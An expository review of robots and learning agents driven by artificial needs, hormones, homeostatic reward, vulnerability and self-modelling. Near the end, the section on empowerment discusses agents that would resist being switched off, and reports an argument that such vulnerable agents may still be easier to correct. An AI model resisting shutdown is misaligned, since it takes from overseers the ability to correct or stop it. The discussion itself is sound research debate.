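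Even such a limited metabolism could matter for behaviour. In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010) studied robots evolved under the constraints of an artificial metabolism. When they changed those constraints, the robots adapted and anticipated less well, even when the new constraints were much less severe. The researchers take this as support for basing a robot's motivation on its energy supply. But a controller that evolved under one pattern of energy supply may do badly under any other, whether the energy comes from bacteria or a battery.

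### Is it a symbiosis?

The builders' second phrase, "artificial symbiosis", is easier to defend. The bacteria supply the electricity, and the machine houses them, feeds them and removes their waste. *Energy and metabolism* (2018), a chapter on such robots, stresses that each side depends on the other. This was hardly true of EcoBot-II, in which people supplied the flies, but it was true of EcoBot-III. Its pumps would have stopped if the bacteria had died, and the bacteria would eventually have starved if the pumps had stopped. In Di Paolo and Thompson's test, arrows would therefore run in both directions between the bacteria and the pumps.

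These arrows concern whether the machine's parts keep working, and for the bacteria also whether they stay alive, but not how the parts came to exist. The pumps would work as before on mains electricity, and if the bacteria died, someone could refill the cells from a sewage works. The bacteria do not need the robot either, since they were already living in a sewage works when the researchers collected them. Unlike a battery-powered robot, this one contains something that can die, but the death of the bacteria does not damage the rest of the machine.

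A defender of the EcoBots can reply that animals depend on microbes too. A cow cannot digest the cellulose in grass by itself. Microbes in its rumen, the first chamber of its stomach, ferment the cellulose and release fatty acids that the cow absorbs. We still consider the cow alive and its metabolism its own, so the defender can argue that relying on other organisms to digest food does not disqualify the EcoBots either.

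This reply answers the objection that the robot cannot digest its own food. Both the cow and the robot keep their microbes in a warm or sheltered chamber with little oxygen, bring in food and remove waste, and both would stop working without what the microbes supply. But the cow turns the fatty acids into fat, milk and glucose, and it digests many of the microbes and builds their amino acids into muscle. An EcoBot receives electrons, which pass through its circuits to the cathode and end up in water, so no part of its body comes from its food.

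The cow also has a metabolism in each of its own cells, whereas an EcoBot has none without its bacteria. Biologists have raised mice with no gut microbes on sterile food, and the mice live because their own cells can use whatever the gut absorbs.

One could try to avoid this problem by counting the bacteria as part of the robot, so that the combined system includes a metabolism. A brewery also includes a metabolism if we count its yeast, but EcoBot-III is more plausibly a single system because its bacteria power the pumps that feed them. Even so, the bacteria would maintain only themselves, and the motors, membranes and electrodes would wear out as they do in any other machine.

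Mitochondria resemble an EcoBot's fuel cells more closely than gut microbes do. They supply most of the energy in an animal's cells, descend from free-living bacteria, and, like the fuel cells, pass electrons from food to oxygen. But a cell uses much of that energy to make proteins and membranes, including those of new mitochondria. More efficient fuel cells would let an EcoBot move more often. To resemble a cell in this respect, it would need a way to use the energy to build its own parts.

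## What do artificial needs and hormones add to a robot's behaviour?

EcoBot-II had one need and no choice about how to meet it, because a circuit switched its motors on and off at fixed voltages. A robot that must find both food and warmth needs a way to choose which to look for first. Since the 1990s many roboticists have borrowed one from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and have given parts of their programs names such as "hunger" and "pleasure". These programs affect how long a robot lasts, but critics dispute whether the names are more than labels.

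### From shortfall to action

The usual program keeps one internal variable for each need, such as energy or temperature. Every variable drifts away from its set point as time passes. The deficit, d, measures how far it has drifted, from 0 at the set point to 1 at the limit where the robot counts as dead. A cue, c, also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the robot senses something that would reduce the deficit. Together they give the strength of a motivation:

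m = d + d × c.

The robot then acts on its strongest motivation. Suppose it has an energy deficit of 0.6 and no food in sight, so its motivation to eat is 0.6. Its warmth deficit is 0.4, but it senses a heat source with a cue of 0.8, so its motivation to seek warmth is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. The robot therefore seeks warmth. In McFarland's two-resource problem, the cue stops a robot from leaving a resource too soon.

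The same rule can kill the robot, because a cue can almost double a motivation. A robot with an energy deficit of 0.98 will still turn aside for warmth if its warmth deficit is 0.5 and the heat source is close by. In one Lego robot built on this plan, each step of warming reduced the warmth deficit by 0.01 and added 0.003 to the energy deficit, while each step of searching added 0.002 to both. If its energy deficit is 0.95, it has 25 steps left to find food. If its warmth deficit is also 0.6 and it passes a heat source with a cue of 0.8, its motivation for warmth is 1.08, and it stops there for seven steps. This raises its energy deficit to 0.971 and leaves it only 14 steps to find food.

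### Hormones for rivals and predators

Lola Cañamero and Orlando Avila-García, who built the Lego robot, found that the rule worked well enough for a single robot in a walled arena a metre square. Bright patches of floor served as heat and dark patches as food. When they added a second robot, the first could keep returning to whichever resource was nearby until its other variable reached the limit. The robots also bumped into each other and pushed each other off the food.

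The two researchers added an artificial hormone, a number that changes how the rest of the program responds to the sensors. Its level rose when either variable neared its lethal limit and when the robot sensed its rival. The hormone reduced the weight α that the program gave to cues in a fuller version of the rule,

m = d + d × α × c.

With α at 0, the starving robot in the example compares 0.95 with 0.6 and keeps looking for food. The hormone could also cancel the bumper signal when the robot faced its rival, so the robot pushed instead of backing away.

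In 16 runs of about five minutes each, the hormone restored a stable alternation between feeding and warming. When a robot detected its rival approaching, it left the food and drove straight at the rival. It pushed the rival if neither of its own variables was near the limit, and otherwise turned away. A single number produced both behaviours, though Cañamero and Avila-García remark that an observer could see aggression in the pushing and fear in the turning away.

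They then gave a robot a third variable, "integrity", to represent an organism's need to avoid tissue damage. This robot was the prey, and it lost integrity whenever a second robot, the predator, touched the wire ring around it. It could recover integrity in a nest in one corner of the arena. The prey's sensor pointed forwards and seldom detected the predator, so sightings had little effect on its behaviour. The new hormone rose with each sighting and took about nine seconds to fall by half. While the level was raised, the prey registered its integrity deficit as up to 0.5 higher than it was. The prey then spent significantly more time seeking the nest and recovering there, and it interrupted feeding and warming more often to do so. The hormone worked as a short memory of danger, but it did not record where the predator had been.

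Later work treats such signals as pain. *The effects of stress and predation on pain perception in robots* describes tests of how stress alters a robot's perception of pain under different levels of predation. It starts from the premise that pain does not strictly follow damage, as in chronic pain.

Cañamero and Avila-García had to set the hormone's rates of release and decay by trial and error. In animals, the level of a hormone can itself regulate the receptors that respond to it, which affects how behaviour develops. Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2018), in *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots*, modelled this process to see whether it could help robots adapt too. Two robots with the same program could then respond differently to the same hormone after operating in different environments. Lones, Cañamero and Lewis, in *Epigenetic adaptation in action selection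 environments with temporal dynamics*, tested such a mechanism in demanding arenas with three resources, which could move or become unavailable. A designer still has to write the rule for how sensitivity changes, but no longer has to guess the right sensitivity for every arena in advance.

### A signal for things going well

The hormones in the Lego robots responded to trouble. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) tried a hormone that responds to success. They call it pleasure, in the broad sense of liking something. Their robot, a small humanoid called a Nao, walked around an arena two metres square. Red balls on the walls were food and green balls were drink. The robot's energy and hydration deficits, each on a scale of 0 to 100, grew by 0.4 a second, and each "bite" took off 10. If both deficits started at 20 and the robot found nothing, it would die after 3 minutes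 20 seconds.

The program again used the weight α. Suppose the robot has a food deficit of 50 with no food in sight, and it is drinking from a ball that gives a cue of 1. It keeps drinking while its drink deficit times (1 + α) exceeds 50. With α at 0.1 it stops when the drink deficit falls to about 45, and with α at 0.6 it continues down to about 31. A high α therefore makes the robot persistent, but it also makes the robot easier to divert, because the same calculation applies when it is searching for food and sees a drink. With α at 0.6, a drink deficit of 32 is enough to divert it.

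The pleasure hormone separates these two effects. With it, α is one hundredth of the hormone level, which rests at 10. A bite releases about 16 units, so α jumps from 0.1 to about 0.26, then loses half of that increase in 3.3 seconds. The robot in the example now drinks until its deficit is about 40, but while searching it still ignores a drink unless the deficit is above 45. Lewis and Cañamero measured roughly this pattern. With the hormone, the robot was about as persistent as with α fixed at 0.35 and about as easily diverted as with α fixed at 0.1.

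They compared the hormone with three fixed values of α, in ten runs each of up to six minutes. To measure how well the robot met its needs, they calculated its discomfort as

D = 100 − √((100 − d₁)(100 − d₂)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two deficits. An ordinary average would give a robot with deficits of 100 and 0 a score of 50, although it is dead. This formula gives it 100. In the easy arena, both resources were plentiful and in plain view. In the harder one, the food was in one area and the drink in another, with a box in the middle that blocked the view.

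| Weight on cues, α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, harder arena | Deaths in ten runs, harder arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the easy arena. In the harder one, the robots with α at 0.6 were the most comfortable on average, but more of them died than robots with α at 0.35. They spent more time reducing the smaller of their two deficits, which let the larger one grow towards its limit.

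The hormone did no better than a well-chosen constant. Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned it, and they value it mainly because it lets a designer adjust persistence without also making the robot easier to distract. Each setting was also run only ten times, so even if two settings were equally dangerous, a gap as wide as 2 deaths against 5 would appear about a third of the time. Only the failure of the lowest setting is beyond reasonable doubt.

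Another experiment separated pleasure from nourishment. The arena had six food balls but only two drink balls, and in some runs the robot received 40 extra units of hormone simply for drinking or eating. Four in ten robots died without the extra hormone, compared with one in ten when they received it for drinking and three in ten when they received it for eating. This is suggestive, but a difference of four deaths to one could again easily be due to chance.

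Average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 when drinking gave the robot extra pleasure, as expected if the robot made better use of the scarce resource. It also fell, to 52.2, when eating gave extra pleasure, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected. They attribute this to the robot eating for longer, becoming much thirstier than hungry, and then drinking for longer too. They acknowledge that such a robot could also encounter a resource that is very pleasant but does it little good. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) also combined needs with preferences, in a simulated agent that learns to balance them.

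### Needs that other people meet

Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had needs that it could not meet by moving around. Its three drives were for company, for play with toys and for rest. The first two could leave their target range through too little stimulation or too much. When nobody was there, the drive for company drifted out of range, and Kismet's expression and movements invited people to come closer. When someone came too close or moved too much, the drive left its range in the other direction, and Kismet drew back. People tended to adjust what they were doing, which brought the drive back into range.

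Kismet's drives made it easier for people to interact with it, which is useful in a sociable robot. But its motors and computers did not depend on company. If everyone had gone home, its drive for company would have reached an extreme value without harming the hardware.

### Is the hunger the robot's own?

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) criticise a whole style of robot design by asking how anything could be significant for a robot itself and not only for its designer or an observer. Domenico Parisi had argued that roboticists should model what goes on inside the body as well as outside it, and had given a simulated robot inputs for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke think those inputs have meaning only for an observer. Di Paolo similarly rejects the idea that adding a box labelled "Emotion" to the diagram of a robot's program can supply what the robot lacks.

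The Nao experiments illustrate the complaint. Lewis and Cañamero gave energy and hydration the same limits, the same rate of loss and the same gain per bite, to keep the choice between them as simple as possible. Someone could therefore swap the two names in the program, and the colours of the balls, without changing how the robot fared. Water and sugar could not be swapped in an animal, because they do different things in its cells.

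The Nao also had physical needs, but its program did not use battery charge or motor temperature to calculate hunger or thirst. The battery ran down and the joint motors heated up, so the researchers stopped between runs to recharge the battery and cool the motors. A robot that had "died" of thirst could walk again after the break.

This objection applies to the claim that a robot with such a program has needs of its own, not to the experiments themselves. Lewis and Cañamero call their hormone an abstract model, and they used it to study how such a signal changes decisions. An invented variable suits this purpose better than a real one because the experimenter can set it exactly.

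A defender of that claim could answer that an animal's hunger is also a signal, carried by hormones and neurons, and is distinct from a shortage of food. That is true, but the animal's signal tracks a shortage that will harm it. A robot's signal can track one too. In Steels's arena in Brussels, the robot's attraction to the charging station grew as its actual battery emptied, so at least that signal tracked something the robot needed to run. The designer still decided how strongly an emptying battery should pull the robot towards the charger.

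### Robots that could really be hurt

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, make much the same complaint, that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and leave open the question "whose goals?" They answer that a machine should have the overriding goal of preserving itself, as organisms do. They hold that in organisms with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help regulate behaviour, and they propose building machines with something equivalent.

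Man and Damasio's proposal relies on soft robotics, which makes robots from flexible materials instead of rigid metal and plastic. A soft body is easy to cut, stretch or puncture, and sensors throughout the material could detect the damage. A soft robot would lose integrity because something had torn it, whereas the prey robot in the Lego experiment lost integrity because its programmers had decided that contact with a wire ring should count as damage. Man and Damasio also want to use methods for combining several senses, which could relate what the robot sees and hears to the condition of its body. They suggest that such a machine might then acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its behaviour that resembles feeling.

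A soft skin with damage sensors would answer part of the objection. Programmers chose both the limits at which the Nao died and its response to them, but the point at which a soft skin tears depends on the skin. A designer would still have to choose how the robot responded to damage. A damage sensor does not by itself make damage matter to the robot, and a designer could connect the same sensor so that the robot sought out sharp objects. That robot would soon be in pieces, whereas a Nao with its hunger reversed would stay physically intact, but its destruction would not show that staying intact had ever mattered to it.

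Engineers already had several of the components when Man and Damasio wrote. Markvicka and colleagues had made a soft electronic skin that detects and locates damage at several sites, and other groups had made soft circuits that heal themselves. But a complete robot whose motivations depend on the state of its own vulnerable body remains a proposal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) still uses the word "hypothetical" for the robotic systems that Damasio and other neuroscientists have discussed. Yoshida and colleagues favour agents that learn by treating a reduction in drive as a reward, and they present real robots as a potential application.

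## Can an agent learn from its own needs alone?

The robots with artificial needs used a programmer's rule to compare hunger with thirst. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. The programmer usually decides what earns a reward, such as a point for every block a robot picks up. If a robot could calculate its rewards from the state of its own body, it might learn to look after itself without anyone listing the right actions.

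### Reward as a fall in drive

In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals choose actions that reduce their drives. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) mentions Konidaris and Barto's early attempt to use Hull's drives in reinforcement learning. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin then developed the idea into a mathematical theory of how animals learn.

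If hᵢ is the present value of a regulated quantity and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. With n and m both equal to 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points. Suppose an agent's water is 0.3 below its set point and its energy is 0.4 below. Its drive is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A meal that restores its energy to the set point reduces the drive to 0.3, so the reward is 0.2. If the agent had not been thirsty, the same meal would have reduced the drive from 0.4 to 0, giving a reward of 0.4. An unmet need therefore makes satisfying a different one less rewarding, and Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of this in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

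They require n > m > 1. Straight-line distance, where n = m = 2, just fails this condition. (Their paper wrongly gives m = n = 1 as the straight-line case, and the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues swaps the two letters.) The condition matters most when only one need is unmet. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single deviation d produces a drive of d². Cutting the deviation from 0.9 to 0.8 then earns a reward of 0.17, while cutting it from 0.4 to 0.3 earns only 0.07, so food is worth more to a hungrier agent. With straight-line distance, both cuts would earn 0.1.

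The same condition makes the agent cautious. Suppose its only deviation is 0.5, and it can choose between a certain meal of 0.2 and an even chance of 0.4 or nothing. With a drive of d², the certain meal earns 0.16 and the gamble earns 0.12 on average. If the drive were straight-line distance instead, both would earn 0.2 on average. With either drive, eating more after reaching the set point increases the drive and earns a negative reward.

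### Why the agent stays near its set points

Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size, where γ is a number below 1. If the drive goes through the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the total discounted reward is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, so together these terms contribute −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to every later drive, which gives

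R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so it earns the most reward by minimizing the discounted sum of its later drives. Seeking reward and staying near the set points are therefore the same task. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set points, but the algebra also works for an endless path if the drive stays bounded.

The result depends on discounting. Suppose one agent goes straight from a drive of 0.5 to 0, while another goes from 0.5 to 0.8, stays there for a step and then drops to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns 0.348. With γ = 1, both earn 0.5, because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall and only the starting and final drives count. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount the future. However, it shows only that an agent must discount if its rewards are differences in drive. An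 agent penalized at every step in proportion to its drive would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting.

The derivation also doesn't depend on D measuring a bodily need. If D were a robot's distance from a lamp, the same proof would show that maximising reward keeps the robot near the lamp. The theorem shows that an agent will regulate whatever its drive measures, so whether the agent maintains itself depends on what its designer chose to measure.

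One further consequence concerns death. If the path stops after T steps and the program counts nothing afterwards, the total becomes

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹D_T) − γᵀD_T.

The last term equals what the agent would have lost by remaining at drive D_T forever. The agent is therefore penalized for starving to death, because it dies with a high drive, but not for dying suddenly with every need satisfied.

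### Acting before anything is wrong

Ashby's homeostat did nothing until a magnet had passed 45°, but an agent that takes future drives into account can act earlier. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day the rats' temperature fell significantly, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents could start warming themselves at the cue or do nothing, and they learned to warm themselves because this reduced the total deviation. Yoshida and colleagues add that such an agent may temporarily accept a larger deviation, as a body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection.

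Learning by trial and error is dangerous if some errors are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agents avoid this danger because they are punished for small deviations long before they reach large ones. One agent started 30 units from its set point and never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. But the internal state in these simulations changed only when the agent moved it, one unit at a time. An animal's energy falls by itself, as did the charge of Pitonakova's robots. It can run out before the animal has learned to find food.

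An agent also needs its reward soon enough to connect it with the action that produced it, and a drink takes time to reach the blood. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much drive will fall. In 1969, McFarland had found that thirsty animals learned to peck a key that sent water to their mouths, but not one that sent it directly to their stomachs, although both routes satisfied their thirst. On this account, the animal learns from an estimate of how well food or drink will meet its need. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is attractive but supplies no energy.

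During eLife's review of the paper, one participant objected that obesity and drug-taking violate the premise of homeostasis. The published version deals with overeating by adding a bonus to the reward for very palatable food, and the simulated agents then settle above their set point. This reproduces the behaviour, but Keramati and Gutkin had to add the bonus by hand. With the bonus, earning the most reward no longer keeps the agent closest to its set points.

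### From a few states to a moving body

Early experiments used only a few states and actions. *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) applied deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, so that agents could handle rich sensory input and continuous motor control. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) had already compared several ways of turning drive into reward and found that using the difference in drive between steps worked best. One possible reason is that when drive is penalised at every step, an agent can reduce its total penalty by dying early.

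In these simulations, agents learned adaptive behaviour from low-level control of their motors. This is an advance on the robots with artificial needs, which only chose between behaviours that programmers had written. The 2025 review describes whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating internal states, because an agent has to travel to reach food.

The review also reports progress on agents with several needs. Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over what to do next, which worked better than a single learner in complex environments. Yoshida (2025) suggests that a network with memory could also learn how to adapt when the rewards for its choices change, since its internal state carries information about which choices were rewarded. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) found that agents planned ahead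 when resources were sparse, although optimal control and evolutionary algorithms produced their behaviour. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* makes the bolder claim that agents can keep acquiring new behaviours from bodily information and motivation alone.

There is less evidence from physical robots. The review mentions one that learned in this way and concludes that the method is robust enough for real-world systems. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, a social robot called Mini used a program that had learned in simulation. Mini's deficits started at 50 units, which gave it a well-being score of 50 out of 100. Over 300 time steps it mostly kept the score around 90. It could not reach 100 because it could reduce only one deficit at a time while the others grew. Mini regulated these numbers well, but its hardware does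 not need water, so its thirst is open to the same objection as the Nao's.

### A network that depends on what it recognises

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) wanted a closer connection between an agent's needs and its ability to function. They criticized earlier systems, including Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, for merely keeping arbitrary values within a range that someone had labelled "homeostatic". Their system is a small neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The digits can change its learning rate, which sets how much the network alters its connections after each image. Digits from 5 to 9 raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 lower it.

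Every 100 images, the network decides whether to "ingest" the current digit. It classifies the digit to predict how ingesting it would change the network's learning rate. It then tests itself on the latest images with both the current rate and the predicted one, and ingests the digit only if the predicted rate gives more correct answers.

The researchers made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". The most frequent swaps came every 100 images, or 500 times in each pass through the data. At that frequency, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network continued to improve. With no swaps, the constant rate was the most accurate, and it kept a small lead up to about ten swaps per pass. These results are averages over 20 runs. The pattern was similar with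 pictures of clothing. When calm and turbulent periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate quickly in turbulent periods but did not lower it afterwards.

Man and colleagues conclude that making a learner vulnerable can help it adapt, but their pseudocode supports a more modest conclusion. The predicted label determines the change in learning rate, whether or not the prediction is correct. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets the higher rate that goes with an 8, and only after a test shows that this rate helps. The mistake therefore does not harm the network the way drinking from the wrong bottle would harm a person.

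The advantage may come from testing different learning rates and keeping the better one. A control whose rate varied randomly did badly, but it did no testing. A more informative control would randomly choose whether to try a higher or a lower rate, then test it in the same way. If this control did equally well, the dependence on digits would have contributed nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their method with standard ones for adjusting the learning rate, such as Adam.

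They distinguish their system from ordinary reinforcement learning by saying that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game". But the pseudocode contains no way to lose, because the network goes on to the next image no matter how badly it classifies.

### Helping a partner

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether agents that learn from their own needs would help each other. In the simplest of their three environments, one agent, the Possessor, controls the food. At each step it can either eat or pass food to a Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

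They compared four kinds of Possessor. One responded only to its own energy. Another could also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third, with affective empathy, half of the Partner's drive was added to the Possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner.

The fourth Possessor had both kinds of empathy. Over 20 runs, only the two with the combined drive learned to keep the Partner alive, so observing the Partner's need was not enough.

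This result is unsurprising given the drive values, which are about 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. Without coupling, feeding a hungry Partner never reduces the Possessor's drive. With coupling, feeding the Partner reduces the combined drive by about 1.47, while a hungry Possessor can reduce it by about 2.94 by eating. The coupled agent therefore has a reason to help, but when hungry it has a stronger reason to feed itself first.

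The Partner's death also ended the run for the Possessor, but the uncoupled Possessor did not learn to keep the Partner alive. Based on the formula for a path that stops, this may be because a well-fed Possessor loses no reward when the run ends, if the program counts nothing afterward.

In the second environment, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. Each agent used 0.003 units of energy a step, started to count as dead at one unit from the set point, and gained 0.1 from a meal. Yoshida and Man also made a harder version in which the Possessor could not read the Partner's energy directly. Each agent had an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. The average number of steps for which both survived was as follows:

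| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 342 to 356 | 2,147 | 2,625 to 2,812 |
| Untrained decoder | 295 to 368 | 1,628 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the expression to the Possessor. An unfed Partner that starts at its set point lasts 1/0.003 = 333 steps, so agents with only cognitive empathy did hardly better than if they had never shared. Even an untrained decoder helped when the drives were coupled, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain.

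In the third environment, both agents moved freely on a plane. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it, and each agent had a 0.05 per cent chance per step of an accident that put it in this state. Each agent had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, because it might later need its partner to rescue it. Without coupling, the agents still did not learn to help.

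### Set points, death and damage

In all these experiments, somebody chose what the agent should need. Yoshida and Man say that homeostatic parameters are fundamental to an agent's viability rather than arbitrary, yet they decided that the Possessor should prefer high energy to low, and by how much. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets both the set points and the exponents in animals. On their account, drive measures how improbable a state is for a species that has survived by staying within certain bounds, but the agents in these experiments have no such history.

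A defender could reply that an animal may not have stored set points either. According to "settling point" theories, an animal's weight stays steady because opposing processes balance, without any stored target. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a drive function whose lowest point lies where the processes balance describes such a system equally well. That makes their theory more general, but it weakens the drive function as evidence of a need, because Ashby's pendulum also has an energy function whose lowest point is at the centre.

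Death in a simulation is usually just as artificial. The program ends the run, restores the agent's energy and starts again. The agent keeps everything it learned, so it can learn from its own death, which an animal cannot do.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose to change this. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a state that it cannot recover from and that no external reset will undo. They call it vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, motors or decision-making make such a state more likely. A simulation could blur an agent's vision as its energy falls, weaken its motors as they wear or erase parts of its memory. Yoshida and Man similarly define vulnerability as a feedback loop in which a poor internal state makes that state harder to regulate.

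A vulnerable agent that slows down as it loses energy has to look for food much earlier than one that moves at a constant speed, even if both have the same set point. Suppose an agent's energy e starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 a second. If it always moves at 0.5 metres a second, it can travel 50e metres before it stops, so losing half its energy halves its range. If its speed in metres a second instead equals e, its range is 50e² metres, which is still 50 metres on full energy but only 12.5 on half.

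Vulnerability also addresses part of the complaint about the Nao, whose two needs were interchangeable. If low energy slows an agent's legs and low water blurs its vision, swapping the two needs would change how well the agent does. But the designer still writes the rules that connect the needs to the body, and the computer running the agent stays intact when the simulated body fails.

### Would vulnerable agents generalise and care?

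Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerability and mortality would make agents better at coping with new situations. An agent that can be damaged has to predict how its actions will affect its own sensors and motors as well as the world. To survive for long, it must understand causes that hold across many situations, because habits that suit only one will eventually fail. A body that can be damaged can also improve, as when an agent gains a tool or becomes more open to learning under stress. As support, they cite work in which agents that used their internal state to switch between behaviours outperformed standard ones, especially in complex environments. This shows that information about the body is useful, but not that the risk of irreversible death improves learning.

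Their argument about care also starts from the need to survive. Other agents can expand or limit what an agent can do, and over time cooperation often opens more possibilities than conflict, so protecting others may benefit the agent. They add that a vulnerable agent has no fixed boundary, because it controls even its own body imperfectly, and so it might come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself.

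The experiments by Yoshida and Man, which the paper cites in support, are at best mixed evidence for this. Agents on the plane could be immobilised and depended on each other for rescue, but they helped only after the designers added the partner's drive to each agent's own. A defender can fairly object that the agents did not look far enough ahead. With the discount factor of 0.99 used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, while each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. An agent that looked further ahead might have learned to help.

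Even then, the agent's reason to help would depend on how useful the partner was to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues give eldercare as one setting for such agents, but a frail person may be able to do little for a robot. The coupled drive avoids this problem because the partner's need counts whether or not the partner can help in return.

### Keeping options open

Christov-Moore and colleagues favour empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future, over relying on set points alone. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time. An agent that can reach eight situations has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent can reach only one, so it has zero bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore tends to avoid death, as well as injuries or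 traps that would leave it with fewer options.

The Maximum Occupancy Principle is a related method that rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and states. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that such agents explore freely when they have plenty of energy but go directly to food when energy runs low, even though they are not rewarded for surviving. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a "pet" move more, but only when the agent's program represented the pet's states. This result also depended on what the designers chose to include.

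These methods remove the need to choose a set point for each internal quantity, and they give an agent something to do once its needs are met. But designers still decide which situations count as different, how far ahead the agent looks and which states end its options. The methods also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would then have no options left. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. None of the experiments they cite tested whether an agent would let someone switch it off.

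## Can robots repair, re-model or rebuild their own bodies?

Damage to a simulated body disappears when the program restarts, but a real robot's broken leg stays broken until someone or something repairs or replaces it. Engineers have given robots four abilities that could help. A robot can compensate for the damage by finding a new way to walk. It can model its own body to work out which leg has changed and by how much. Its material can heal, as when a cut in a soft skin closes. It can also replace the leg or add another. Researchers use words such as "recovery" for all four, but compensating and modelling do not repair the leg.

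### Working out what has broken

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. Its program searched the possible flat arrangements of eight limbs, such as a chain or a branching tree, for the one that matched the real robot.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then generated 15 models of the robot's body and adjusted them until their simulated tilts roughly matched the real one. Very different models can match the result of a single movement, so the program next searched for the movement on which the models' predictions differed most. The robot carried it out, and the program adjusted the models to fit all the results so far. After 16 movements, the program kept the most accurate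 model.

Suppose three models predict that waving a leg in the air will tilt a robot's body by 1, 1 and 2 degrees, but that pushing down with it will tilt the body by 0, 10 and 20 degrees. Waving the leg would do little to distinguish the models. If the robot pushes down and tilts by 11 degrees, the second model becomes much more plausible than the others.

The program then tested gaits on the best model, so the robot did not have to learn to walk by physical trial and error. When the researchers ran 30 of these gaits on the real robot, it generally moved forwards, though not exactly as far as the model predicted.

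Next, the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The program started modelling again, keeping the arrangement of limbs and changing only their lengths. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length, now 9.7 cm, was wrong by 2.2 cm on average. The new model was good enough to produce a gait that moved the robot forwards again.

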